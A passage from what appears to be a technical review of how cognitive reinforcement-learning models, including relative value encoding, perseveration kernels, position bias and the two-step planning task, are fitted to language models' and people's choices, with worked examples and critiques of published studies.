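Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) propose a simpler cause in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. During training, people repeatedly choose the better option of each pair, and they may later choose it again partly out of habit. Across 15 datasets with about 700 people, a model that combined reward learning with repetition predicted choices better than several models that rescale rewards.

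Neither account applies to the language models in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, because the prompts listed the outcomes without showing which machine the model had chosen. The model therefore could not repeat its earlier choices or give more weight to outcomes it had earned. People and language models can have a similar $\omega$ for different reasons.

### The wording of feedback

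That earlier study also tested more prompt wordings. Hayes and colleagues used the eight-machine game with 20 training rounds and 30 runs per version. They analysed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B, the two of four models that learned the task well. The baseline prompt listed both outcomes of a round on one line. One alternative added how much more or less, in dollars, each machine had paid than the other. Another put each outcome on its own line and removed the round numbers. Two more kept the baseline record but added a request before the model chose. One asked it to rate its feelings about the two machines, and the other asked it to estimate what each would pay.

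The table gives the share of correct choices. The figures for all six conflicting pairings are averages calculated from the study's results.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo: $18 or $21 | GPT-4 Turbo: all six | Llama-2-70B: $18 or $21 | Llama-2-70B: all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Comparisons added | 3% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| One outcome per line | 87% | 91% | 50% | 62% |
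| Rate feelings first | 30% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Estimate payoffs first | 97% | 95% | 80% | 91% |

The payoffs were equally informative in every version, yet GPT-4 Turbo went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right about the $18 and $21 machines. Splitting the lines removed most of its bias but had no effect on Llama-2-70B's. Estimating the payoffs first worked for both models, presumably because the model then only has to compare two dollar amounts it has just written.

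An $\omega$ fitted to one prompt therefore measures that language model with that wording, and a different layout of the same record could give a very different value. The comparisons also don't show whether the network rescales each payoff, as it might, or simply favours a machine whose letter often appears near the word "more". Replacing "4 dollars more than" with "+4", or adding comparisons with machines from other pairs, would help separate these possibilities.

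### Relative value inside gemma-7b

All four language models in the five-task study had been further trained to chat or follow instructions, and that training could have caused the bias. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the eight-machine game on gemma-7b, a Google model with 7 billion weights trained only to predict text. With comparisons in the prompt, it chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time, so it got at least three quarters of the conflicting pairings wrong. With the neutral prompt, the rate was 61%, just below a perfect player's 62.5%. The published paper describes the model's bias as robust, but the preprint's appendix reports weak learning and no obvious bias with the neutral prompt. The gemma-7b results are therefore evidence that a model can show the bias without chat training when the prompt spells out the comparisons.

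They also recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in the network's final hidden layer at the last token before the choice. Each prompt version had 100 runs of the 28 transfer pairings, or 2,800 choices. For each unit, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its activity from the differences in absolute value and relative value between the first and second machine listed. To avoid false positives from so many tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.00000016.

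| Units whose activity tracked | Neutral prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value | 3% | 72% |
| Absolute value | 19% | 2% |

Some units tracked both, so the rows overlap. With comparisons, no unit tracked absolute value alone.

The correlation shows that the layer contained information about relative value just before the choice, and far more when the prompt included comparisons, but not that the network used this information to choose. With comparisons, the choice and the relative value nearly always agreed, so a unit that signalled only "choose the first machine listed" would also correlate with relative value. Adding the actual choice to the regression would help separate the two, although there are few cases where they differ. Changing the activity and seeing whether the choice changes would give stronger evidence.

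The percentages don't measure how much of the network is devoted to relative value, either, because a single signal can be spread over most of a layer's units, and each of them would count. In the fitted equations, the player rescales a reward when it arrives and stores the result, but the recordings come from the moment of choice. The network could just as well have read the comparisons back from the prompt then. Recording its activity as it processes each outcome would test encoding more directly.

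### Reasoning models

The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and in most conditions they had to answer without reasoning first. Later evidence is indirect. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between two gambles, either with the odds stated or with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to reason before answering, chose much like a player who maximises the average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5.

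Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs hardly affected GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, affected Gemini 2.5 Pro more, and moved the conversational models much further from payoff maximising. Ge and colleagues did not regroup the options into new pairs, so their experiment does not measure relative encoding. But a model that calculates averages from a record should be able to rank the eight machines correctly, as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B mostly did once they had to estimate payoffs. Running the eight-machine game on reasoning models with comparisons in the prompt would test whether they still calculate the averages when they can already read which machine won each round.

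## Repetition and position preferences that do not depend on reward

A language model that picks Planet X forty times in a row may have learned that X yields high reward, but other causes could produce the same run. The model may be perseverating, which means repeating earlier choices regardless of reward. It may have a position bias and prefer X because of its letter or because it comes first in the question. Or it may be copying a pattern, since it was trained to continue text and forty lines that each record a visit to Planet X make another "X" likely, even if no visit was rewarded.

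A model that includes only learned values has no parameters for the last three causes, so they distort its other parameter estimates, mostly the learning rates and the inverse temperature.

### Choice kernels and the position term

To represent these preferences, analysts add two terms to the softmax rule:

$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{\beta V_t(a)+\kappa C_t(a)+bF_t(a)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V_t(k)+\kappa C_t(k)+bF_t(k)}}$$

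The choice kernel $C_t(a)$ tracks how often and how recently the player chose option $a$, and the perseveration weight $\kappa$ sets its influence. $F_t(a)$ is 1 if the prompt lists option $a$ first and 0 otherwise, so $b$ measures position bias. The kernel changes after every choice:

$$C_{t+1}(a)=C_t(a)+\eta\,[x_t(a)-C_t(a)]$$

where $x_t(a)$ is 1 if the player just chose $a$ and 0 if not. This is the Rescorla-Wagner update with choices in place of rewards.

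With $\eta=1$, the kernel reflects only the last choice. With a smaller $\eta$, the influence of past choices decays gradually. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.3 and a player picks A ten times, then B once. The kernel is now 0.68 for A and 0.30 for B, so it still favours A, whereas with $\eta=1$ it would favour B.

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, connects this to an old distinction in psychology between the law of effect, in which reward causes repetition, and the law of exercise, in which performing an action is enough to cause repetition. Past choices can predict the next one well under either law. In one test, simulated players with no habit chose among four options with drifting payoffs. A version of Llama fine-tuned on their choices, with every reward removed, gave the option they picked next a typical probability of 62%, compared with 68% when rewards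 were included and 25% for guessing. Players who follow reward also repeat their choices, so a predictable sequence of choices is not evidence of perseveration.

Hayes and colleagues included the position term when they fitted their five bandit tasks, and its average was 1.176. For two options of equal value, the chance of picking the first one listed is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.176}} = 0.76$$

The replies were deterministic, so 76% describes the distribution of choices across many prompts, not the probability of a choice on any one prompt. The bias matters mainly when values are close. On a scale from 0 to 1, it could outweigh a value difference of about 0.06 in training, where the average inverse temperature was 20.2, and about 0.10 in the transfer test, where it was 11.3. In the eight-machine game, these differences would be roughly $1 and $2.

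The effect of position bias on the data depends on whether the prompt lists the options in the same order each round. Hayes and colleagues shuffled the order every round, so a model that favoured whichever machine was listed first would switch between machines and appear noisy. If the order never changes, the same bias produces long runs on one option and looks like a habit or a learned preference.

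### Habit and unequal learning imitate each other

A player who learns little from losses keeps choosing an option that has stopped winning, which resembles a habit. To see how closely, suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both options start with a value of 0.5, and the inverse temperature is 5. One player learns from every outcome at a rate of 0.3 and has a one-step kernel with a weight of 1. Another has no kernel and learns at a rate of 0.70 from wins and 0.23 from losses. The table gives the chance that each picks A again when A is the only option tried so far, and includes a player with equal rates and no habit for comparison.

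| Outcomes of A so far | Equal rates, no habit | Equal rates and a habit | Unequal rates, no habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 68% | 85% | 85% |
| Win, loss | 44% | 68% | 68% |
| Win, loss, loss | 29% | 52% | 51% |
| Win, then three losses | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Loss | 32% | 56% | 36% |

After a first win, the second and third players are almost the same through two losses and still close after a third loss. They differ clearly only in the bottom row, where A has never won, because unequal learning can only preserve the effect of an early win, while a habit forms after any choice.

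Kentaro Katahira warned in 2018 that a model with two learning rates will yield unequal rates when fitted to a player who learns equally but has a habit. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this in simulations. They also showed that a model with a kernel and a single learning rate will indicate a habit when fitted to a player who only learns unequally. They recommend a hybrid model with a kernel and two learning rates, which identified the right process in their simulations.

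They then had 143 people play a version of Palminteri and colleagues' task online. Fits with two learning rates and no kernel showed the usual positivity and confirmation biases. Both biases disappeared when the model included a gradual kernel, but not when it included a one-step kernel. This probably explains why the 2017 study favoured confirmatory learning over perseveration, since its perseveration model used only the last choice. In Sugawara and Katahira's reanalysis of the 2017 data, the positivity bias vanished, while the confirmation bias shrank but stayed statistically significant. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* applied the same three-way comparison to choices between avatars that reacted well or badly and, as its title indicates, also favoured perseveration.

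Palminteri reached a milder conclusion in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which pooled nine experiments with 363 people. Adding a gradual perseveration kernel reduced the confirmation bias, but it remained significant in most of the experiments and overall.

The hybrid model is itself biased towards that result. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025) fitted a model with a habit term and equal learning rates to people's choices in ten experiments. It then simulated new choices from each person's fitted parameters and fitted the hybrid model to them. These fits showed a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, although the simulated players had none. Part of the error came from the usual prior, which pulls the perseveration weight towards zero, so the learning rates have to account for the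 remaining repetition. Without priors the error was smaller, but in a typical task it took about 7,000 choices to disappear, and the experiments had only 96 to 720 choices per person.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in the real data with the bias in their habit-only simulations. When bias was measured as the plain difference between learning rates, five of the ten experiments still showed a confirmation bias, as did the ten combined, with an average difference of around 0.1. So people probably do learn somewhat more from outcomes that support their choices, but by much less than the early fits suggested.

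### Designs that separate them

Several behaviours that seem diagnostic of perseveration do not distinguish it from confirmatory learning. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulations, both produced a strong preference between two equally good options and slowed adaptation after a reversal. Slow adaptation therefore cannot establish that a language model has a habit. Wang and colleagues use "perseveration" for DeepSeek-V3.2's long stays with the planet that had been better, but a player that had no habit and barely learned from losses would do the same.

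Katahira proposed a regression test that checks whether a recent reward weakens the influence of the one before it. The test worked for players with a positive habit in a task with several reversals. But in an ordinary bandit task, habits of every strength produced the pattern that was supposed to indicate unequal learning.

A task that includes forced choices or options of different risk may better separate asymmetric learning from perseveration. Sugawara and Katahira refitted data from a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues that had both features. People in that experiment learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones. This asymmetry remained when the model included a choice kernel, and the fitted perseveration weight was close to zero.

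Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a design with four options. Two pay 2 points on average and two pay 1 point. Within each pair, one option's payoffs vary twice as much as the other's. In the learning phase, the player repeatedly chooses between a high-paying and a low-paying option and sees both outcomes. In the test phase, the player chooses between the two high-paying options, and between the two low-paying ones, without feedback. The player chose the options in each test pair about equally often during learning, so a habit of repeating past choices favours neither.

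Confirmatory learning does favour one option in each pair. If the confirmatory learning rate is three times the disconfirmatory rate, and the player always picks the high-paying option during learning, the value of the variable high-paying option settles near 2.44 and that of the steady one near 2.22. The order reverses for the low-paying options, which the player passes over, with values near 0.56 for the variable one and 0.78 for the steady one. A preference for risk would favour the variable option in both pairs, so the design rules out that explanation too. Vidal-Perez and colleagues have so far tested the design only in simulation.

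The sample-size problem is easier to solve with language models. No human participant will make 7,000 choices, but an analyst can pool runs of one network with one prompt, as Hayes and colleagues did with 30 runs at a time. Pooling assumes that the runs share the same parameters, which is easier to defend for a fixed network than for a group of people.

Most existing fits lack this protection. The models that Schubert and colleagues compared for Claude v1.3 differed only in their learning rates, and each fit in the first experiment used 96 choices. A habit could therefore have inflated the estimated asymmetry between Claude's learning rates. In the worked example, a modest habit made equal rates of 0.3 look like 0.70 and 0.23.

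In the five-task study by Hayes and colleagues, the fitted confirmatory learning rate was much higher than the disconfirmatory one. The prompts in their earlier study did not mark which machine the model had chosen. If the prompts in the five-task study didn't either, neither a habit nor a confirmation bias can explain the difference. Something else must then have produced it, such as the falling learning rate that Godara described.

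### Stubborn choices between two planets

The most striking repetition by language models appeared in Wang and colleagues' two-planet study with fixed odds. In one version, both planets had gold 25% of the time. In the other, Planet X had gold 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. The table gives results for the strictest decoding setting, a temperature of 0 with top-p at 0.5.

| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
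|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: rewards per run | 24.6 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| Equal planets: switches after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Unequal planets: choices of the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Unequal planets: switches after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Repeating the same choice doesn't reduce the expected reward when the planets are equally good, and it helped the models when planet X was better. All three came close to the 75 rewards that always choosing X would bring. But the prompt always named X first, and the models almost always tried it first, so this version was an easy test. A version that named the better planet second would show how often the models get stuck on the worse one.

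Wang and colleagues conclude that the models turn a small positional bias into a persistent choice policy. They attribute this to the low learning rates and high inverse temperatures in their fits. On this account, a model updates its value estimates so slowly and follows them so strictly that any early preference becomes permanent.

Position clearly affected the models' first choice but had much less influence on where they settled. With equal planets, Gemini-2.5 chose X 61% of the time at the strictest setting. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose X 55% of the time and DeepSeek 50%. Nearly all of DeepSeek's runs were one-sided, so in about half of them it must have left X early and stayed on Y.

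A player following a very simple rule would produce similar numbers. It starts on X, switches after every loss until its first win, and then never switches again. With a 25% chance of winning each round, it settles on X in 57% of runs. It switches three times per run on average, or after 4% of its roughly 75 losses, and never after a win. Nearly every run is one-sided. The rule has no learning rate, no habit, and no position bias after the first round.

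The rule is not a complete description, because it predicts almost no switches after the opening rounds. Between a third and two fifths of DeepSeek's and Gemini's runs included a later switch, as did more than half of GPT-4.1's. But the rule does show that an average switching rate of 3% can hide very different behaviour before and after the first win.

### The capped inverse temperature

The cap of 5 on the fitted inverse temperature is a more serious problem for Wang and colleagues' explanation. To stay after 97% of losses, a player with two options needs

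$$\beta\,[V(\text{chosen})-V(\text{other})] = \ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} = 3.48$$

With $\beta$ at its limit of 5, the gap between the values must be about 0.70. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a planet that gives a win 25% of the time has an average value of 0.25, and the other planet's value cannot fall below 0. At a learning rate of 0.2, a planet valued at 0.25 would need eight wins in a row for its value to still be 0.70 after a loss. The chance of that is about 1 in 65,000.

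Even with the largest average gap of 0.25, the fitted equations would make a player switch after at least 22% of losses. The models switched after 3% to 9% of losses. DeepSeek's rate at a temperature of 2, about 15%, is also below that minimum.

This argument depends on how the fit coded rewards. The prompt reported a win as 100 gold coins. If the fit had also used 100, values would differ by tens of points and a tiny $\beta$ would be enough. A $\beta$ of 5 would then make every switch nearly impossible, so the occasional switches would have pulled the estimate far below the cap. The reported totals of about 25 per 100 rounds also count each win as 1. Coding rewards as 0 and 1 is therefore much more likely.

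Wang and colleagues concluded that the estimates reflect "genuine over-determinism" and not a distortion from the cap on $\beta$. That conclusion is too confident, because an estimate at its limit shows that the choices were more repetitive than the equations could produce but doesn't identify the reason. With a value gap of 0.25, either raising $\beta$ to about 14 or leaving it at 5 and adding a perseveration weight of about 2.2 would reproduce the 3% switching rate. The low learning rates are also in doubt, because a player who repeats choices regardless of outcome will look like one who hardly learns from outcomes.

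Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their closing discussion and suggest adding perseveration to the model to find out whether the ceiling reflects real determinism or a misspecified model.

The early rounds help somewhat to distinguish the two explanations. Before the first win, both planets have a value of 0, so a player who follows value alone has no reason to stay. A player with a one-step kernel and a weight of 2.2 would stay after 90% of those losses. DeepSeek's early moves to Y fit the value-only player better, but a gradual kernel is weak at the start of a run and would also allow early switches. Wang and colleagues published the choices from every run, so anyone can compare how often the models left a planet before their first win with how often they did so after a long losing streak later on.

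Their later reversal study did not cap the inverse temperature so low. In the model with separate learning rates for wins and losses, the estimates under the random schedule were 7.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 8.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.0 for GPT-5.2. That study coded outcomes as 1 and −1, which doubles every difference between values, so these estimates correspond to 14 to 17 on the first study's scale. The language models and the task were different, but the first study's cap was probably far too low.

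When Wang and colleagues fitted the same choices with an extended model that also updates the unvisited planet, the three inverse temperature estimates fell to 2.5, 5.6 and 3.8. The extra update widens the gap between the two values, so a lower inverse temperature can explain the same consistency. They now warn that a high inverse temperature can be "a catch-all for missing structure", including repetition unrelated to value. Neither cognitive model in the second study has a choice kernel, so how much of the consistency is habit remains unknown.

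### Controls in the prompt

Shuffling the order of the options in the question and drawing new letters for each run prevents position and label preferences from systematically favouring one option. The preferences remain, so the fit still needs a position term. In pilot runs for the reversal study, Wang and colleagues reversed the order of the two planets and tried other letters. The models learned at similar rates and ended up choosing the better planet in every version. The researchers chose the letters E and V because the order affected choices less with that pair, which suggests that early choices did depend on the labels. These checks make position an unlikely cause of the late choices, but they can't rule out a habit of repeating choices, which would favour whichever planet the model happened to choose.

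Another useful control is to remove the model's favourite option. In a game with three planets, the experimenter could wait until the model has settled on one and then offer only the other two. If the record lists all outcomes, the better of these two may not be the one the model visited more often, so learned value and habit can predict different choices. The transfer tests by Hayes and colleagues similarly separate machines from their usual partners.

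The experimenter can also edit a language model's record of past trials in the prompt, which is impossible with a person's memory. Suppose a model has mostly chosen X, X has earned high rewards, and the question always names X first. The table gives the next choice that each of these possible causes predicts after one edit, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

| Cause of repetition | Swap X and Y throughout the record | Change X's wins to losses | Attribute the visits to another player |
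|---|---|---|---|
| High learned value | Y | Y | X |
| Perseveration | Y | X | No preference |
| Position bias | X | X | X |
| Copying a pattern | Y | X | X |

The third edit assumes that perseveration applies only to the model's own choices. Copying should not depend on who made the visits, as long as the lines keep the same form. A record that alternates between X and Y is another test, because copying predicts the alternation will continue, while a positive one-step kernel predicts a repeat of the last choice.

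Several causes can operate at once, and a strong preference may hide a change in a weaker one. If the provider reports token probabilities, the experimenter can measure how much each edit shifts the odds of X even when the model's answer stays the same.

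## The two-step task: planning versus repeating what paid

In a bandit task, a choice leads directly to its reward, so a player who plans and a player who only repeats rewarded choices usually pick the same option. The two-step task distinguishes them by putting a chance event between the choice and the reward.

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people each play 201 rounds of the two-step task in a brain scanner. They chose between Tibetan characters, but the versions for language models present the task as a story about space travel.

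The player first chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time (a common transition) and the other planet 30% of the time (a rare transition). Two aliens live on each planet. The player trades with one of them and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning, but the 70/30 odds never change.

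The most informative rounds are those in which a rare transition ends in treasure. Suppose the player boards ship X, which usually goes to X, but lands on Y and finds treasure there. Model-free learning raises the value of the action that came before the reward, so ship X becomes more attractive. Model-based learning values each ship by where it is likely to go and the rewards expected there. Ship Y goes to Y more often than ship X does, so finding treasure on Y makes ship Y more attractive.

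### One round in numbers

In this example, every value starts at 0.5, treasure counts as 1 and junk as 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each planet has only one alien, to keep the arithmetic short. The treasure raises the value of the alien on Y to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

The model-free player makes the same update to the ship it boarded. Ship X is now worth 0.75 and ship Y is still worth 0.5.

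The model-based player works out the value of each ship from the values of the planets:

$$Q_{MB}(\text{ship X}) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q_{MB}(\text{ship Y}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

The hybrid model assumes that a player does both calculations and blends them with a weight $w$:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{MB}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a)$$

Ship X is then worth $0.75 - 0.175w$ and ship Y is worth $0.5 + 0.175w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.25/0.35$, or about 0.71. The player prefers to board ship X again if its weight is lower than this, and ship Y if it is higher. A player with a $w$ of 0.6 therefore plans a good deal but still tends to repeat its choice after this kind of round.

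The exact turning point also depends on how the reward reaches the ship. In Daw and colleagues' model-free learner, the value of a ship moves partly towards the alien's old value $V_2$ and partly towards the reward itself:

$$Q_{MF} \leftarrow Q_{MF} + \alpha\,[V_2 - Q_{MF}] + \alpha\lambda\,[r - V_2]$$

The worked example uses $\lambda = 1$, where only the reward matters. At $\lambda = 0.57$, the median estimate in people, ship X's value rises only to about 0.64, and the preference changes at a $w$ of about 0.59.

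### Two ways to score the choices

The simpler method is to count how often the player boards the same ship again, depending on what happened in the last round. The table gives these stay probabilities for the worked example, with an inverse temperature of 5. The middle column uses a weight of 0.39.

| Last round | Model-free ($w=0$) | Mixed ($w=0.39$) | Model-based ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | 78% | 72% | 62% |
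| Rare transition, treasure | 78% | 64% | 38% |
| Common transition, junk | 22% | 28% | 38% |
| Rare transition, junk | 22% | 36% | 62% |

The model-free player responds only to the reward. For the model-based player, a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward, so reward and transition interact. Analysts usually fit a logistic regression that predicts staying from the reward, the transition and their interaction, and treat a positive interaction as a sign of planning.

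Daw and colleagues found both patterns. The reward effect was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the interaction in 10. People also perseverated, tending to repeat their first-stage choice whatever had happened.

The other method fits the hybrid model to the whole sequence of choices by maximum likelihood. The median $w$ was 0.39, and the middle half of the group lay between 0.29 and 0.59.

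The size of the interaction depends on how consistently the player chooses, as well as on how much it plans. In the middle column of the table, the interaction is about 17 percentage points. Doubling the inverse temperature to 10 raises it to about 23 points, although the player plans no more than before. The hybrid fit estimates the inverse temperature separately, so the fitted weight can, in principle, distinguish more planning from less noise.

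The hybrid model is a rough description even of people's choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used data from 548 people who played 200 rounds each. On participants held back for testing, the hybrid model had an average BIC of 255.2, barely better than the 257.9 of a purely model-free learner. An automated search, in which a language model wrote candidate equations as code, produced models that averaged about 221, whether the search started from the model-free learner or the hybrid.

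Other researchers have proposed specific additions to the hybrid model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) lets $w$ change from round to round with recent surprises and lapses, whereas the hybrid model keeps it constant. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, build on earlier work in which a model with directed exploration beat the hybrid on two of four human datasets and did about as well on the other two. A player who boards a ship to check on a neglected alien could therefore distort the fitted $w$.

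### GPT-3 among the aliens

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the task in 200 runs of 20 rounds, at a decoding temperature of 0. GPT-3 was less likely to board the same ship again after a rare transition than after a common one if it had found treasure, but more likely if it had found junk. They concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. They contrasted this with three well-known trick questions, on which GPT-3 had given the intuitive but wrong answer every time.

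The two tests support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The mixed player in the table would pass both, since 64% is below 72% and 36% is above 28%. Passing is evidence against a purely model-free player, but it doesn't show how much model-free learning is left. Measuring that requires the overall effect of reward or a fitted $w$.

The difference after treasure was much clearer than the difference after junk, with test statistics of −6.16 and 2.33. Planning could explain this. A planner values a planet by the better of its two aliens, so treasure can raise the planet's value immediately, while junk from one alien may not lower it much because the other alien may still be good.

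We can tell little about GPT-3's strategy from its earnings. Judging by the sample sizes of the two tests, it found treasure in about 52% of rounds, compared with an average of 50% for random play. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a planner and a simple model-free learner on the same task and tuned each to earn as much as it could. Both found treasure in about 56% of rounds. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning earns no extra reward on this task.

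A bigger problem is that the wording of the prompt reveals where each spaceship usually goes. *CogBench*, which follows Binz and Schulz's method, prints the prompt in full. The prompt does not give the 70/30 odds, but it calls the ships "the spaceship to planet X" and "planet Y". Daw and colleagues told participants that each first choice led mainly to one of the two second-stage states, but did not tell them which one, so participants had to learn this by playing.

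The names also make a much simpler strategy possible. In the example that *CogBench* prints, the last line of the history records a rare transition, in which the player took the ship for Y but landed on X and received treasures from a trade there. A network that picks the planet named nearest to the latest "treasures" will answer X. It will then have switched ships after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would, but without using either ship's odds. Neutral names, such as ship M and ship N, would remove this shortcut because the network would have to learn from the history where each ship usually goes.

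### GPT-4 and Centaur

*CogBench* used the same 20-round game, with 100 runs per model, on a wide range of models available in early 2024. It scored each model by the interaction between reward and transition. The proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored well above them. Scores also tended to be higher for bigger models and when the prompt asked for general principles first.

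A language model can show a larger interaction than people do without planning more. The language models ran at temperature 0, whereas people choose noisily, so some of the gap may come from consistency alone. *CogBench* also suggests that good performance on the task can indicate model-based behaviour, but its appendix notes that model-based and model-free strategies earn the same on average. A correlation between performance and model-basedness scores across language models would therefore more likely reflect a general ability to follow the game. Fitting the hybrid model to these runs would at least separate $w$ from the inverse temperature.

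A more recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the two-step task to examine whether Centaur's architecture resembles a human one, not just whether it predicts well. It lists three components that any player of the task needs: a way to learn gradually from feedback, a way to evaluate first choices using the transition structure, and a memory that links the first choice to the final outcome. Some evidence supports the memory requirement in people, who rely less on planning when a second task occupies their working memory.

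The requirement to evaluate choices using the task's transition structure is harder to defend. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* treats switching after a reward that followed a rare transition as characteristic of a mechanism that does this, but simulated players without such a mechanism switch in the same way.

### Model-free learners that look like planners

Akam and colleagues built several of these players. They mostly used a simplified task in which planning earns more treasure. Each planet has one alien, and common transitions happen 80% of the time. One planet gives treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 rounds.

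The simplest imitator, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", treats the last outcome as a signal for which ship to board next. It distinguishes four situations (treasure on X, junk on X, treasure on Y, junk on Y) and learns which ship to board in each by ordinary model-free updates. It ends up with a fixed rule of boarding ship X after treasure on X or junk on Y, and ship Y in the other two cases. This rule produces a strong interaction between reward and transition, even though the player never considers where a ship will take it.

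A regression that includes earlier rounds distinguishes the rule from planning, because the rule uses only the last round, while the influence of earlier rounds on a planner's choices fades gradually. The regression doesn't detect a second imitator, the "latent-state" player. This player assumes that either X or Y is the good planet at any time, updates the probability of each after every outcome, and boards the ship it associates with the planet more likely to be good. Its choices look almost the same as a planner's on both the simplified and the original task.

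Even the plain model-free learner, which ignores the transition when it updates its values, shows the interaction in the simplified task. When its values strongly favour one ship, that ship is usually the right one. From the right ship, common transitions mostly end in treasure and rare ones mostly in junk. Rounds that end in treasure after a common transition, or in junk after a rare one, therefore include many in which the learner already strongly preferred the ship it boarded, and it boards that ship again because of that preference.

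Adding a regression term for whether the last choice was correct removed this false interaction, but also cut the planner's genuine interaction by about a third. In the original task the problem is tiny because transitions and rewards are both so noisy. But Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that fairly small changes to the design can make purely model-free players produce the interaction. Anyone who adapts the task for language models should therefore simulate such players first.

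The table compares the four players on the simplified task. The treasure rate for the reward-as-cue player is calculated from its rule.

| Player | Interaction after one round | Earlier rounds matter | Rounds with treasure | If the ships swap destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model-free | Yes, but the correction removes it | Yes | 59% | Relearns from rewards |
| Reward-as-cue | Yes | No | About 60% | Keeps following the old rule |
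| Latent-state | Yes | Yes | About the same as the planner | Keeps following the old rule |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | 65% | Adapts once it notices the new transitions |

Akam and colleagues doubt that these imitators explain most of the human results, because a player would need long practice to discover the rule and people play only about 200 rounds after learning how the game works. This argument is weaker for a language model. A prompt that names each ship after its planet reveals the rule before the first round, even though twenty rounds are too few to discover it by trial and error.

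*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on a version of the task with 75/25 transitions. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities switched at random between episodes. The training algorithm was model-free, but with its weights frozen after training, the network showed the stay pattern that neuroscientists conventionally attribute to planning.

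The result shows that a trained network can learn from rewards differently from the procedure that trained its weights. It does not establish that the network planned, and according to the paper, other interpretations are possible. The transitions stayed the same throughout training, so the network could have learned a fixed link from the reward's location to the next action. The reward probabilities also stayed the same within each episode, and in Akam and colleagues' simulations, a plain model-free learner showed a false interaction under similar conditions.

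### Instructions and muddled models

The signature can also mislead in the other direction, by making a player who plans appear partly model-free. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave participants fuller instructions than usual, and the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence.

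The companion article *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that the new instructions told a story. It suggests that many people in earlier experiments may have planned with a wrong idea of the game, and that analysts mistook the results for model-free learning. For instance, someone who believes that a rare landing means the ships have changed routes would reasonably board the same ship again if that landing led to treasure, and the hybrid model would give this person a low $w$.

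Reward can have automatic effects even when the instructions are clear. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalysed data from a story-based version of the task in which people were told that the position of the options on the screen was irrelevant. They were still more likely to choose the same position again after a reward. An analyst could check a language model for this by testing whether it chooses the first-listed ship more often when its last choice of a first-listed ship was rewarded.

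Given these findings, the prompt affects what the task measures in a language model. The prompt can state the odds, only hint at them through names, or leave the model to infer them from the record, and each version is a different test. In the last version, a low $w$ could mean that the model failed to work out the transitions, not that it worked them out and ignored them. Asking the model where each ship usually goes would help distinguish these cases, but a correct answer would not show that it uses this knowledge to choose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found from people's mouse movements that some knew the structure of a task without choosing accordingly.

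### Versions that separate the accounts better

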